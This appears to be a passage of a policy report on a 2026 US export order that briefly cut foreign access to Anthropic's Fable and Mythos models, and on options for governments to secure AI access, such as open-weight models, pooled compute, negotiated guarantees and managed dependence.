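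**The legal basis** was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a kind of private notice that BIS has also used to stop chip sales. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, which is an odd basis for barring Canadians and Danes. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

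The harder problem is that customers receive Fable's answers but never the model itself. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, which also let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. For foreigners inside the United States, the order relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt releases the technology behind the model.

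Commerce could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's legal theory at least plausible. Model weights are clearly technology, but controlling them alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff and not its customers. Some of the model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology. To justify banning every foreign user on that ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers.

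A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Three days later Commerce let a set of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable, which returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing.

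### What data centre owners learned

Governments kept control of their data centres in June. Britain's Isambard-AI, for example, could run the same jobs on 13 June as the day before. But it had no copy of Fable, and its owners could not have bought one at any price.

Using a different cloud company didn't help either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026), a paper on the limits of national AI capability, notes that customers of several large cloud platforms lost the models at the same time. The duty to comply fell on Anthropic, so it didn't matter who owned the servers or which country they were in. Governments and businesses in allied countries got no warning and usually had no contractual right to compensation.

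The harm was probably small, because the models were three days old and customers could go back to an older one. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do much more damage.

President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not see the US order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He has a good case, since American customers lost access too. But it is less reassuring that American organisations got Mythos back first, while on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign cyber-defence partners. A foreign government that needed the model to protect its power grid would have had to wait for the US government to agree.

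Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard American process for judging such risks and the lack of remedies short of a ban. Until the United States has both, a foreign government has little basis for predicting when it might lose access to a model.

### Open-weight models on chips at home

A government's most direct protection is to download an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw weights already on its own machines. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the closed ones.

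Running an existing model costs little compared with training a frontier model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it released in July 2026. At $40,000 each, those chips would cost about $2.6 million. Isambard-AI has enough chips for about 85 such installations, but researchers already use them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for running models for government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

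Kimi K3 falls behind the strongest closed models on the most demanding work. When British and American government testers had it try to break into a simulated company network, it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a test on 41 software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. A government could use Kimi K3 to sort security alerts or review code, but an attacker with a better model might find flaws that it missed.

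The supply of future open models is also uncertain. China could stop its companies from releasing them. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia and many smaller companies publicly defended open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and keep enough chips to run them. A government can lose access to a model hosted by a foreign company almost as easily as to a closed model, even if the hosted model's weights are public.

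A domestic data centre still leaves a government dependent on chip suppliers, but it turns a possible overnight loss of compute into a slow decline. This gives the government time to negotiate or find another supplier.

### Pooled capacity among allies

Several small countries can share a cluster that none could afford alone, as members of the EU's EuroHPC programme do. Sharing also offers some protection if one site fails. But if all the members buy American chips, a single American decision affects the whole pool. Members also need to agree who gets the chips in an emergency, because the country that hosts them will have the most practical control.

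A pool could go further and train its own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with Europe's decision to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe was an ally but could never fully trust American assurances.

Galileo shows that allies can build an expensive alternative to GPS, but AI models go out of date much faster than navigation satellites. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, allies that pooled $1 billion to train a frontier model would need almost $6 billion to match the frontier two years later. They would also need to put their best researchers and most of their chips into one project, whereas the EU plans to spread its new chips across several sites.

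A shared model that was a year behind might still be worthwhile if China stopped releasing open models. While it still releases them, a pool would get more from sharing the cost of running and testing existing models.

### Negotiated guarantees

Governments could also ask the United States to promise continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. The most useful exemption would let allied cyber-security agencies keep a model when the public loses access, since they have the strongest case for having it in a crisis.

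A contract with Anthropic or OpenAI can't provide this by itself, because both companies have to obey the US government. A promise from that government would be worth more, but it would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, the reason given in June. A fixed notice period might be more useful than a general promise. Even 30 days would give a hospital time to move to another model, and the whole June dispute lasted less than that.

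Some countries have more to bargain with than others. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, and the United States needs both. The UAE offered investment and accepted limits on working with China. A small country without a comparable asset would do better to negotiate as part of a group. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a reason to support such guarantees. However, commercial interests did not prevent the June order.

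### The case for managed dependence

Several policy groups think most countries should accept some dependence and make it less dangerous. Brookings (2026) calls this "managed interdependence". A government would list what it depends on at each layer, find other suppliers where it can, and require systems it can move between suppliers. Georgetown's research centre CSET adds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it.

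The cost argument is strong. Woodward and Rogoyski say no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier models. They think a country with a limited budget would almost certainly gain more security today from fixing old software and weak passwords than from training a model. Most known AI-assisted attacks exploited ordinary weaknesses like these.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) applies the argument to Europe. It recommends faster permits, more electricity and deeper capital markets, and opposes excluding cloud companies because of their nationality. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act would instead set four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, which would effectively keep non-European companies from operating the most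 sensitive systems.

The tiers make sense for a limited set of uses. A European operator would protect health or police records from an American warrant better than an American operator could. But it would not help a hospital get new Nvidia chips or keep access to a closed American model, so applying the rule to all public services would raise costs without removing these larger dependencies.

Governments can also use managed dependence as an excuse for doing nothing. A government that uses both OpenAI and Anthropic is still exposed to the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using suppliers from different producer countries, which in practice means the United States and China, plus an open-weight model run domestically. Many US allies would refuse to run sensitive services through a Chinese company, so the domestic model is their only real backup.

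That backup has to work when the main model becomes unavailable. Hospital staff need to know how to switch, and the smaller model has to handle the hospital's records and language well enough to be safe. The paper recommends regularly testing the switch for services that matter to security. A government could start by turning off the foreign model for a day and recording which services stop.
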